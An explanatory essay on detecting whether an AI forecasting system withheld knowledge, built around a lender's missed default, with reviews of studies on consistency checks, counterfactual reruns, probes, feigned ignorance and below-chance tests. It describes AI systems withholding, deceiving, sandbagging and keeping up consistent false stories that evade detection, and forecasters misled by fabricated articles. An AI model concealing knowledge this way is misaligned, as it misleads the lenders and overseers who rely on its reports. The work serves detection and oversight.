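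The most direct follow-up is Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with a news search, had a mean squared negation error of 0.047, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points between the two probabilities' total and 100%. The supplier's gap of 14 points would be unremarkable for this system. The researchers then trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This cut the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. It seems that the reasoning for one question often contained something useful that had not reached the forecast for another. (Some of the gain may come simply from running the forecaster more often, as averaging ten runs on the same question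 gave 6.6%.)

A lender would welcome a step in its software that revises forecasts to make them consistent, but this step would also erase the contradictions that an investigator wants to see. The lender should therefore keep the original forecasts.

### A forecast lower than its parts imply

Negation errors show little about what a system knows. It is more informative when the system's answers about a cause contradict its forecast of the effect. Suppose the system gives a 60% chance that the supplier broke the loan condition and a 50% chance of a missed payment if it did, but forecasts only a 6% chance of a missed payment. The first two answers imply a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) of both a broken condition and a missed payment, so the overall chance of a missed payment must be at least 30%.

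Another of the ten checks, called expected evidence, makes the size of the conflict clear. The chance of a missed payment must equal its chance in each case, weighted by the chance of that case:

0.06 = 0.5 × 0.6 + *x* × 0.4,

where *x* is the chance of a missed payment if the supplier kept to the condition. The solution is *x* = −60%, which is impossible.

The trader buys a contract on a missed payment for 6 cents and sells half a contract on a broken condition for 30 cents. The trader also sells a third contract for 50 cents. It pays a dollar if the supplier misses the payment after breaking the condition, and refunds the buyer if the supplier doesn't break the condition.

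| What happened | Missed-payment contract | Half contract on breach | Conditional contract | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, missed payment | +94¢ | −20¢ | −50¢ | +24¢ |
| Breach, payment made | −6¢ | −20¢ | +50¢ | +24¢ |
| No breach, missed payment | +94¢ | +30¢ | 0 | +124¢ |
| No breach, payment made | −6¢ | +30¢ | 0 | +24¢ |

The guaranteed 24 cents is the difference between 30% and 6%. If these answers accurately reflect what the system believed, it had the information to make a much higher forecast. That makes a failed search less likely, but the system may not have put the information together. The question about the loan condition may also have suggested that there was a breach.

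### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Decisions also imply probabilities. If the lender tells the system to flag every borrower with a risk of at least 20%, and it flags the supplier, that decision conflicts with a forecast of 6%. The significance of such a mismatch depends on how closely the model's statements and decisions normally agree.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this in nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked for one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision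 was plain, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve were in groups of three, and the answers within each group should match. For instance, one group could ask whether to screen the patient if the rule is to screen at a risk of at least 10%, whether to accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, and whether to screen if missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless test.

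They then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 outputs. For the decisions, the chance of a "yes" rises with *z*:

ln[P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = *a* + *b* ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)], with *b* > 0.

They estimated *a* and *b* for each decision on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the outputs and predicted the rest. They scored the predictions by concordance, the chance that the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. For yes-or-no outputs, concordance equals the AUC, a common score for detectors. Concordance reached 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models.

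For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other outputs, measured as improvement over guessing. If guessing scored 0.50, the inferred belief 0.90 and the stated probability 0.88, the share would be 0.38/0.40, or 95%. Weak models' stated probabilities summarized their other outputs much less well, and these models often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was framed as a bet. The strongest model's decisions switched close to the thresholds in its instructions.

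A mismatch between a forecast and a decision is therefore more surprising in a strong model than in a weak one. The experiment doesn't show that a strong model's stated probability is safe to trust when the model has something to hide, because it gave the models no reason to hide anything. It also averages over hundreds of cases, so concealment in one of them would hardly change the result. And *z* is inferred from the outputs, so a system that ignored the supplier's note in both its decisions and its forecast would have a low inferred belief that matched its forecast.

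Chance can produce a mismatch too. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. The lender should repeat both the forecast and the decision, and compare the averages.

### Honest contradictions and consistent concealment

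A contradiction is weak evidence of withholding if honest forecasts often contain them. o1-mini had no evident reason to conceal anything on the questions it was asked, yet it failed 58% of the negation checks. Even if withholding systems always failed that check, a failure would be only about 1.7 times (1/0.58) as likely from a withholding system as from an honest one. For a check that honest forecasts fail only 5% of the time, that ratio could be as high as 20. The overseer therefore needs to know how often the same system fails the check on comparable questions.

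How questions are asked greatly affects how consistent a model's answers are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) put related questions to three models in separate chats, and the answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When the same questions were asked in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for an open Google model. When a model's earlier answers are in the same chat, it can make the next one fit them whether or not it is hiding something, so an investigator should ask in separate chats. Measured consistency also depends on how the probability is obtained. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the same open model had a negation error of 0.293 when the researchers took the probability from its choice of first word, and 0.122 when it stated a number.

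Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that irrelevant details in the prompt can also increase inconsistency tenfold in forecasts about stock returns. This is a problem for the lender, because a file that contains a warning note may also contain more irrelevant details.

When a system is built from several models, they can also contradict each other without any of them withholding anything. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four specialist models one question each about which sector would produce the year's largest stock market listing by an American AI startup. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no specialist knew that, and their probabilities added up to 250%. Components of the lender's system can contradict each other in the same way if one estimates the chance of a broken condition and another estimates the chance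 of a missed payment. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes more generally that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully obey the laws of probability.

Conversely, a system can conceal what it knows without contradicting itself. Suppose it has read the note but answers every question as though it hadn't. It gives a 3% chance that the supplier broke the loan condition, a 50% chance of a missed payment if it did, and a 4.6% chance if it didn't. Together, these imply that the chance of a missed payment is 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.046, or about 6%. The answers are consistent, so no trader could guarantee a profit by betting against them, and a system that never received the note might give the same ones.

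Models differ in how well they keep up a false story. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers instructed models to deceive and then asked them a follow-up question. OpenAI's o1 gave deceptive answers to 383 questions, deceived again on 91% of the follow-ups, and was consistent with its first answer in three quarters of those. A Gemini model deceived on 544 questions but deceived again on only 7% of the follow-ups. A consistency check would have caught the Gemini model easily and missed much of o1's deception. As in the sandbagging studies, however, the models were acting on instructions.

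### Matched questions

It may help to look at which questions a system answers inconsistently, because its overall inconsistency can't separate ignorance from withholding. If it contradicts itself mainly on questions that involve the fact it is suspected of withholding, and much less on similar questions that don't, general carelessness is a poor explanation.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tested 16 models for deception using matched pairs of puzzles. Each puzzle listed who could contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. One puzzle in each pair had a complete chain, while the other was missing a link but had the same number of people, to keep the difficulty similar. A model that was only guessing should do about equally badly on both. After the puzzle with the broken chain, the researchers asked about a shorter stretch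 with the same gap, to see whether the model could recognise that the link was missing.

As the chains grew longer, most models favored one answer more strongly and more often got the long question wrong but the short follow-up right. Wu and colleagues accept that neither result alone shows deception, since the first could be a sincere systematic error and the second could be a lack of ability, but they regard the two together as strong evidence of it. However, a model that stops checking long lists and treats the chain as complete would produce both results, and this shortcut would become more common as the lists grew. The follow-up was also easier than the original question, so the two were not matched on difficulty, the most important factor in this comparison.

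The lender can avoid this by matching the number of reasoning steps as well as the topic. One set of questions would ask whether the supplier will miss a payment, whether its bank will demand early repayment, and whether it will ask for new terms, all of which depend on the broken loan condition. The matched set would ask the same things about borrowers of similar size and risk, with files of similar length. Some of those files should contain a harmless note, and others a note about something as worrying as the broken condition but of a different kind, such as the loss of a large customer. The lender should choose both sets before seeing any answers, and use the same wording, software and number of repeats for each.

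Suppose the system fails 30 of 40 checks that involve the loan condition and 20 of 40 matched checks that don't. The difference is 25 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so chance would rarely produce it. With ten checks of each kind, the standard error would be about 21 points, and chance could easily produce the same difference. Even 40 may be too few, because one misreading of the supplier's file can affect every question about it. The direction of the errors also helps, since hidden bad news should keep the forecast below what the other answers imply, whereas random errors should push it both above and below.

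If the missed forecast was bad luck, the system should acknowledge the breach and give consistent answers. For example, it might give a 95% chance that the supplier broke the loan condition but only a 6% chance of a missed payment if it did, because the bank had already forgiven the breach. If the system instead searched and failed to find the breach, it should give the breach no more than its usual probability for such borrowers, and contradict itself no more often on these questions than on the matched ones.

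A system that read the note but didn't know what a breach leads to would also be consistent. It would give a high probability of a breach, but too low a probability of a missed payment given a breach. A system that knew both facts but failed to combine them would give the 60%, 50% and 6% from the earlier example. Similar gaps should then appear on matched questions that need the same number of steps.

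Unexpressed knowledge and withholding could both produce forecasts that are too low only where the loan condition matters. One common form of unexpressed knowledge is a habit of staying close to the usual rate. The files with other bad news help to identify it, because a system with that habit should also understate the danger from a lost customer. If the system understates only the danger from broken loan conditions, withholding becomes more likely. A narrower quirk of training would still be possible, so the lender would have to find out whether the gap between the forecasts and the other answers changes with who is asking or what depends on the answer. Finding no gap would not rule out withholding, because the careful withholder gives the same answers as a system whose search failed. However, if the log shows that the note was in the prompt, the careful withholder's 3% chance of a breach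 contradicts a document that the system received.

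## Rerunning the forecast with evidence removed or added

The lender may be able to tell from the log that the model received the loan officer's note, but not whether the note affected the 6% forecast. To find out, the lender can remove the note from the prompt, rerun the forecast and see whether the number changes. It can also add a sentence stating that the supplier broke a loan condition. Both are counterfactual reruns, in which the same system answers the same question with one thing changed.

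### Preserving the original run

The method works only if everything else stays the same. The lender therefore has to keep the prompt, the documents and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The weights are usually the hardest to keep, because most commercial models run on the provider's servers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may change a model without announcing it or changing its name. If the forecast then rises from 6% to 15%, the cause may be the new model rather than the missing note.

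If a system also searches the web, the lender can't rely on a date filter, because leaks like those Paleka and colleagues found are common. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to look for pages that predated 393 forecasting questions with known answers. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On 93 questions with such leaks, reading the most revealing pages improved a model's Brier score from 0.24 to 0.11.

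Researchers who build test environments for forecasters avoid this by freezing the documents. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date. The search ranking depends only on the archive, so a query returns the same results every time. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that can also log each search and article the model opens, and reset and rerun any step.

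With a frozen store, the lender can reuse the original prompt to test what the model does with the note, or let the system search again to test whether it finds the note. The results can differ greatly. For *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) wrote false news articles about companies and measured how often forecasts that had disagreed with an article switched to agree with it. With the article in its prompt, a simple system that searches once switched 80% of the time. When they only added the article to the archive, that system found it in 17% of runs. A re-creation of the AIA Forecaster, a leading commercial system, has ten agents that search separately, and at least one found the article in 88% of runs. A failed search is therefore a much more likely explanation for a miss by the simple system than for one by the re-creation.

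### Measuring random variation

The lender should first repeat the original run with nothing changed, because the forecast will vary anyway. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, but even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and that the batch's size can change how the hardware does the arithmetic. When the lab used software that removed this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical.

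Forecasts can vary a lot between runs even when nothing has changed. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran an unchanged forecaster twice on 500 questions. The two forecasts for each question differed by 6 percentage points on average, even though each was the median of five attempts. If the lender reran the supplier's forecast once without the note and got 12%, it would have learned almost nothing, because the result could reflect this variation rather than the missing note.

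Suppose the lender repeats the original run 40 times, and the forecasts average 6% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/40), or about 0.45 points, so chance would rarely produce a one-point shift. With only three runs of each version, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and the lender could not trust a shift smaller than about 3 points.

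### Removing documents

The lender then removes one document at a time and runs each version of the prompt 40 times. If the forecast stays at 6% without the note, the model may still have taken the broken loan condition into account, because the same fact may appear elsewhere in the file, such as in an email or meeting minutes.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, asked four models questions about long documents and then masked the passage that held the answer. Where the document contained another copy of the fact, 41% to 56% of correct answers survived this masking but failed once the researchers masked every copy. Such copies existed for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, which tend to give the same figure in several statements. The lender should therefore remove every mention of the breach at once. This would show whether the forecast depends on the fact,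 but not which document the model took it from.

If a model could identify beforehand which facts matter, many runs would be unnecessary. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to predict the points on which their repeated forecasts would disagree. The predictions overlapped with the real disagreements less than randomly shuffled lists did. For example, when forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the model expected the airline's cash reserves to matter, but one point on which its forecasts differed was an accounting score of bankruptcy risk.

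A model's citations are also a poor guide to where its answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced facts in retrieved passages, such as dates, with false ones and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original answer must have remembered it from training. This happened in 1% to 16% of the checkable answers, depending on the model. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the remembered answers came with a citation, although the passages no longer contained them. Removing passages one at a time only weakly distinguished remembered answers from those based on the passages, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67.

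The lender could similarly edit the note to record a much more serious breach. If the forecast still doesn't change, the model is making little use of the note's contents. The edit has to fit the rest of the file, because a model may object to an altered source, as the largest model from one family did in about a quarter of cases.

### Adding the suspected fact

Next, the lender restores the file and adds "The supplier has broken a condition of its bank loan" at the top of the prompt. A second version also states the consequence, that the bank may now freeze the supplier's overdraft. A third version adds a neutral sentence of similar length instead, because any addition can change a forecast. When Zhang and Stadie added a genuine article to the prompt for a stock forecast, the decision changed in 22% of cases, compared with 64% for a false article in the same position.

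The lender should also add the statement about the breach to the files of similar borrowers that have kept to their loan conditions, to see how far the fact normally moves the system's forecasts. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that small models given a news item often moved their forecasts in the same direction as human forecasters, but much less. If the supplier's forecast barely moves, the model may already have taken the breach into account, or it may respond weakly to any news.

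The table gives invented averages for the supplier. In each row, the forecasts for the similar borrowers rise from 6% to about 30% when the lender adds both statements, except where the model habitually stays near the usual rate.

| What happened | Original | All mentions of breach removed | Breach stated | Breach and consequence stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair forecast, bad luck | 6% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
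| Failed search | 6% | 6% | 28% | 30% |
| Note in prompt but overlooked | 6% | 6% | 28% | 30% |
| Consequence not understood | 6% | 6% | 7% | 30% |
| Habit of staying near the usual rate | 6% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Withholding | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

If the missed forecast was bad luck, the model had already taken into account both the breach and the bank's decision to forgive it. Repeating the breach therefore doesn't change the forecast, and removing every mention of it lowers the forecast slightly. A failed search and an overlooked note give the same numbers, but the log shows which one occurred.

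Withholding is harder to recognise, because a habit of staying near the usual rate gives almost the same row. The similar borrowers help distinguish the two, since the habit should hold their forecasts down too. If their forecasts rise and the supplier's doesn't, the system is treating this supplier differently, but there could be an innocent reason in the supplier's file. A large rise doesn't rule out withholding either. A model that had been leaving out the breach might include it once the prompt states it openly, and its row would then match the one for an overlooked note. To separate these cases, the lender would have to keep the evidence fixed and change the instructions.

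### Removing articles from a trained forecaster

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, applied this kind of test to a model trained for forecasting. The work came from Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, and Eternis, which develops forecasting models. Goodfire's research software ran the experiments largely on its own, and the researchers reviewed them. They mainly tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model, on open-ended questions such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing on a terrorism charge. Most prompts included a few news articles. The model gave a short answer and the probability that the answer was correct. Its 40% is therefore its confidence in its own answer, whereas the lender's 6% is the probability of a fixed event.

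The model was correct on 86% to 94% of questions, depending on the test set, when the articles mentioned the right answer, and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. This suggests that many of its errors come from missing information. But the two groups contain different questions, and those whose answers have already appeared in the news may be easier for other reasons.

Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions, removed one article at a time, and compared the forecasts with and without it, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. In 460 comparisons, the average moved by more than 5 points. In 107 of those 460, or 23%, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs of the same prompt. In these cases, the article had apparently influenced the forecast without affecting the written reasoning.

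That conclusion depends on the 460 shifts being real, but each average comes from only three runs. Suppose the stated probability has a standard deviation of 6 points between runs of the same prompt. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard deviation of 6 × √(2/3), or 4.9 points, and would exceed 5 points about 31% of the time even if the articles had no effect. The share in the experiment was 35%. The true variation may well be smaller, but Sarfati and colleagues don't report how often the average shifted by more than 5 points when the prompt was unchanged. Their measure of reasoning is also crude. It compares words and characters, so changing a figure or adding "not" would hardly affect it.

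A second experiment added one false article to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%. On 12 questions (2.5%), it adopted the evidence without mentioning the article. A question counted as open if the model mentioned the article in at least one of three runs. The 2.5% is a share of all questions, while the 23% is a share of large shifts, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is more open about false evidence than about real evidence.

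### What the probe added

Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe that reads the model's internal states and estimates whether its answer will turn out to be correct. Across both experiments, shifts in the probe's estimate correlated at 0.57 with shifts in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. Changes in the reasoning text correlated at only 0.22 with the forecast shifts, though that figure covers just the removals. In the 107 silent cases, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. Its shifts were smaller there than in open cases where the forecast moved equally far (0.065 against 0.088).

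Sarfati and colleagues overstate what the probe can do by calling it a "lie detector". The probe and the model's stated probability both estimate whether the model's answer is right, so some agreement is expected. Chance variation that changed the stated probability might well change the probe's estimate too. The probe also doesn't measure what the model believes about the event. In the supplier case, it might indicate that the forecast was unreliable, but not whether the model had registered the broken loan condition.

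The calibration results give somewhat better evidence that a model can have information it doesn't report. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was overconfident: answers it gave a 93% chance were correct 70% of the time. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. But both separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUC of about 0.76, so scaling down the model's high probabilities might have achieved much of the same improvement.

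On another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe did better than the stated probabilities on both measures, with a calibration error of 0.10 against 0.26 and an AUC of 0.78 against 0.69. The AUC advantage remained when the researchers excluded runs whose reasoning had already mentioned a probability. This model's internal states therefore contained information about the quality of its answers that was not reflected in its stated confidence. This is unexpressed knowledge, but of the model's own reliability rather than of a fact about the world.

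### Forcing an answer before any reasoning

The last test used a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster. Sarfati and colleagues inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go, so the model had to answer immediately. On 67% of the test questions, this forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. Its confidence was almost the same either way, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

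The paper also examines the other answers to which the model gave high probability at that moment. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among these candidates, which the paper calls "genuine ignorance". Reasoning corrected only 4% of the wrong forced answers and settled on the same wrong answer in 72% of cases. The model did worst when its probability was spread over many candidates. In the third of questions with the widest spread, it was right 13% of the time even after reasoning, and only 5% of those prompts contained the right answer.

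The lender can't use this test directly, because both answers to a yes-or-no question are always among the candidates. It could instead ask, "What is the greatest threat to the supplier's ability to pay?" and check whether the broken loan condition appears on the list of candidate answers. If it doesn't, ignorance becomes more likely. But the list contains only answers the model was likely to give, and a model trained to avoid mentioning the broken condition might also give it a low probability. "Genuine ignorance" is a reasonable description of the Eternis model mainly because it had no reason to hide anything.

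The same is true of the rest of the study, so none of its results measures how well these methods detect withholding. Silent influence also differs from the lender's problem. In the 107 cases, an article seems to have affected the probability without affecting the explanation, whereas the supplier's note was in the lender's file and may not have affected the probability.

### Misleading evidence

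A forecaster can also miss an event because it relied on false information. Lu and Zhang added invented news articles to an archive of 17.4 million real ones and tested small open models on 500 past questions. A single article moved 56% of the forecasts it opposed across the 50% line. Five articles reporting shortfalls in the reserves of Tether, a cryptocurrency company, raised the forecast probability of its insolvency from 15% to 95%. It made no difference whether the articles appeared to come from a major news agency or an obscure site.

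False articles also mislead larger models. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, adding a false article to the prompt reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of such forecasts on prediction-market questions. Asked directly whether each passage was fabricated, four models flagged 98% of the false ones, but also 46% of the genuine ones. In the AIA Forecaster, a supervising model reviews the ten agents' forecasts. In 29% of runs, it noted that the story rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. It can replace the agents' average only when it is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so its doubts were usually another case of knowledge left out of the final forecast.

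Genuine documents can also make forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues compared eight models' forecasts with and without access to documents, and counted a question as a failure if the average Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% forecast. Access to documents corrected 41 failures and caused 11 new ones. In one case, several models relied on a launch date relayed on social media instead of a newer official statement. In another, models applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin. A lender's system could similarly confuse two suppliers with similar names.

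For this reason, the lender should remove reassuring documents as well as warnings. Suppose the supplier's file contains a letter in which the bank forgives the breach, and removing it raises the forecast from 6% to 30%. The letter was keeping the forecast low. If it is genuine, the missed payment looks like bad luck, but if somebody forged it, the system was ignorant of the forgery. The reruns would give the same numbers in both cases, so the lender would have to ask the bank whether the letter is genuine.

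## Rerunning the forecast with different instructions

The lender can keep the supplier's file the same and change only the prompt's description of the forecast's purpose, audience or consequences. In one version, the forecast will go to the committee that can cancel the supplier's credit. In another, it is a training exercise that nobody will act on. The stakes may properly affect a decision, since a cautious lender acts on smaller risks, but the chance that the supplier will miss a payment doesn't depend on who reads the forecast. If only the stated audience changes and the forecast rises from 6% to 28%, the model probably already had the information when it gave the lower figure.

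The new wording must not add information about the borrower. For instance, saying that the committee is thinking of cancelling this supplier's credit would suggest that the supplier is in trouble. Some wordings may also make a model's forecasts more pessimistic for every borrower. The lender can allow for both effects by running each version of the instructions twice, once with the original file and once with every mention of the breach removed. The averages below are invented.

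| | For the credit committee | As an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 6% | 28% |
| All mentions of the breach removed | 6% | 8% |

Calling the forecast an exercise raises it by 22 points when the breach is in the file and by 2 points when it isn't, so 20 points of the increase depend on the breach being there. With 40 runs of each version and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of that 20-point difference is about 0.6 points.

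This result would show that the model could find the breach and work out what it implied. It wouldn't show why the original run missed it. The model may have read the file more closely when it took the task for an exercise, in which case the original miss came from careless reading, a form of ignorance. To check, the lender can keep the committee as the audience and tell the model to go through every document twice. If the forecast rises to 28%, careless reading is the better explanation. If it stays at 6% whenever the committee is the audience, and the same happens with other borrowers that have broken loan conditions, the system meets the definition of withholding. The cause might still be an operator's instruction or a filter that applies only to committee papers.

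If the forecast stays at 6% in every version, the lender learns little. A system that never understood the note would give that result, but so would one that hides the breach from everybody or one that doesn't believe it is doing an exercise. The lender can try other audiences or plainly ask for full honesty, as researchers have done with censored models, but it can't test every condition under which a system might withhold information.

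### Instructing a model to ignore what it knows

To withhold information convincingly, a system has to give the forecasts it would have given without it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can do this on request, to find out whether such a request would make backtests reliable.

Researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Roughly 200 had resolved before the earliest knowledge cutoff, so the answers were probably in all nine models' training data. The rest were meant to have resolved after the latest cutoff, so that the answers would not be in any model's training data. The models answered both with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction worked, they would forecast the older events no better than the newer ones.

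The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder for a model to suppress.

The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the leak. GPT-4o checked it for references to anything after the date and found none in about 98% of cases. Human annotators reviewed 36 of these cases and agreed with GPT-4o on 94%. The three models trained for reasoning did slightly better on this check than the other six (98.8% against 98.2%) and contradicted themselves less often. Yet their gap in Brier score was larger, at 0.086 against 0.064 when the models answered directly and 0.097 against 0.067 when they reasoned first. Li and colleagues infer that this kind of training teaches a model to build a compliant argument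 for an answer it already has. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and those three models may just remember more.

Leaked knowledge is hard to recognise in a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its reasoning included a statement that such ceasefires are rare and a rough starting estimate of 10–20%. Li and colleagues treat this as a rationalisation of a known outcome, but a good forecaster in 2022 could also have answered 4%.

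The newer events might have been harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training. To check this, Li and colleagues looked at the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. These scored 0.232 on the older events and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. They compare this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, which appears to be the gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the gap averages about 0.07 across the nine models, still more than six times the human difference.

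Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about events in the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ran to about the end of the year. When told to ignore later knowledge, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). Question difficulty can't explain the gap, since the questions were the same, but the models differ in much besides their cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3.2 does not seem to be the better forecaster in general, because it did slightly worse on events after both cutoffs (0.23 against 0.21). Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff. Two versions of one model that differed only in their cutoffs would make a cleaner comparison.

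The paper is also unclear about how it sorted the questions. Its rule should exclude events between April 2024 and January 2025 from the main comparison, yet the two groups together contain every question. If the "unknown" group included events that some models had learned about, the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

Feigned ignorance can thus show up in a model's accuracy over many questions, but not in a single missed forecast. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about 0.25, it takes about 100 questions in each group for a gap of 0.07 to be two standard errors from zero.

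The lender could look for a similar trace among 50 borrowers whose files record a broken loan condition, running each forecast with the notes in the prompt and again without them. A system that suppressed the notes imperfectly might average 9% with them and 6% without, even if its explanations never mentioned a breach. A three-point difference for one borrower could easily be chance, but an average difference of three points over 50 borrowers would be hard to explain that way. It would show that the notes affected the forecasts, but not why the effect was so small, since a tendency to stay near the usual rate would produce the same figures. If a system suppressed the notes completely, its forecasts would show no trace of them.

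### Scoring below chance

Psychologists sometimes test for faked memory loss by checking whether a patient gets more answers wrong than they would by guessing. Suppose an examiner shows a patient 40 pictures, then shows each one again beside a new picture and asks which of the two the patient has seen before. A patient who remembers nothing has to guess, and should get about 20 right. The probability of getting ten or fewer right by guessing is about 0.0011. A patient who scores that low has almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and avoided choosing them.

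The test gives few false alarms because memory loss can lower a score to chance but not below it, and the examiner can calculate how often bad luck will lower it further. It also misses many fakers, because only those who avoid the right answer very consistently are likely to score ten or fewer. A faker who picks the wrong picture 80% of the time will score that low in about 84% of tests, but one who picks it 60% of the time will do so in fewer than 4%. The test can't distinguish a faker who tosses a coin for each answer from a patient with real memory loss.

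Cacioli (2026) notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that scores below chance are rare even among people who fake, so clinicians combine several tests. Cacioli tried the method on three small language models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics under four kinds of instruction, giving 24,000 answers in total. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

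In one condition, Cacioli told the models to underperform, as if they were much weaker. Before collecting data, he decided to pursue the method only if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Under the new instruction, Qwen and Phi mostly gave the same answers as under ordinary instructions, matching on 61% to 89% of questions depending on the subject. Llama did worse, mainly because it favoured options in the middle of the list. It chose E or F 58% of the time, and its accuracy rose by 33 points on physics questions where the right answer was E. Cacioli didn't shuffle the options, so the way the questions were written may explain part of this pattern.

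At least two of the models could avoid right answers. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3% in two subjects. Scores that far below 10% require some knowledge of the right answers. They also show that "underperform" and "avoid the right answer" are different instructions to a model. A larger model told to underperform might do so by avoiding the right answer, so the test may work better on the systems that lenders use.

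In another condition, Cacioli changed only the stated stakes, warning the models that this was a high-stakes test and that people would examine their answers closely for errors. These models had no apparent reason to hide anything, and their average accuracy barely changed, at 42.4% compared with 42.5% under ordinary instructions.

The lender can adapt the test to forecasts by asking the system to choose between borrowers. It would pair each of 40 borrowers whose files record a broken loan condition with a similar borrower that has kept to its conditions, then give the system both files and ask which borrower is more likely to miss a payment. The order within each pair should be random, so that a habit like Llama's doesn't affect the expected score. A system that can't find or understand the notes should pick the borrower with the broken condition about 20 times, and a capable honest system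 should do so far more often. A score of ten or less would suggest that the system is using the notes to avoid picking the riskier borrower.

That conclusion assumes that an ignorant system would pick each borrower in a pair half the time. Borrowers that break their loan conditions might be larger than the others and look safer, and an ignorant system would then pick them less often. The lender should therefore run the same pairs without the notes and use the result in place of 50%. If the system picks the borrower that broke its conditions in 40% of pairs without the notes, chance alone will produce a score of ten or less about 3.5% of the time, roughly thirty times as often as it would at 50%.

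A score below chance doesn't prove intent either. A system that mistakes breach notices for compliance certificates would favor the wrong borrower without withholding anything. It should make this mistake for any reader, so the lender can rerun the pairs with a different stated reader and see whether the score recovers.

A system that withholds carefully, by answering as though it had never read the notes, would score about 20 on this test and go undetected. To catch it, the lender would need a test for concealed recognition, which looks for signs that a system can tell which answer is right even though it doesn't choose it.

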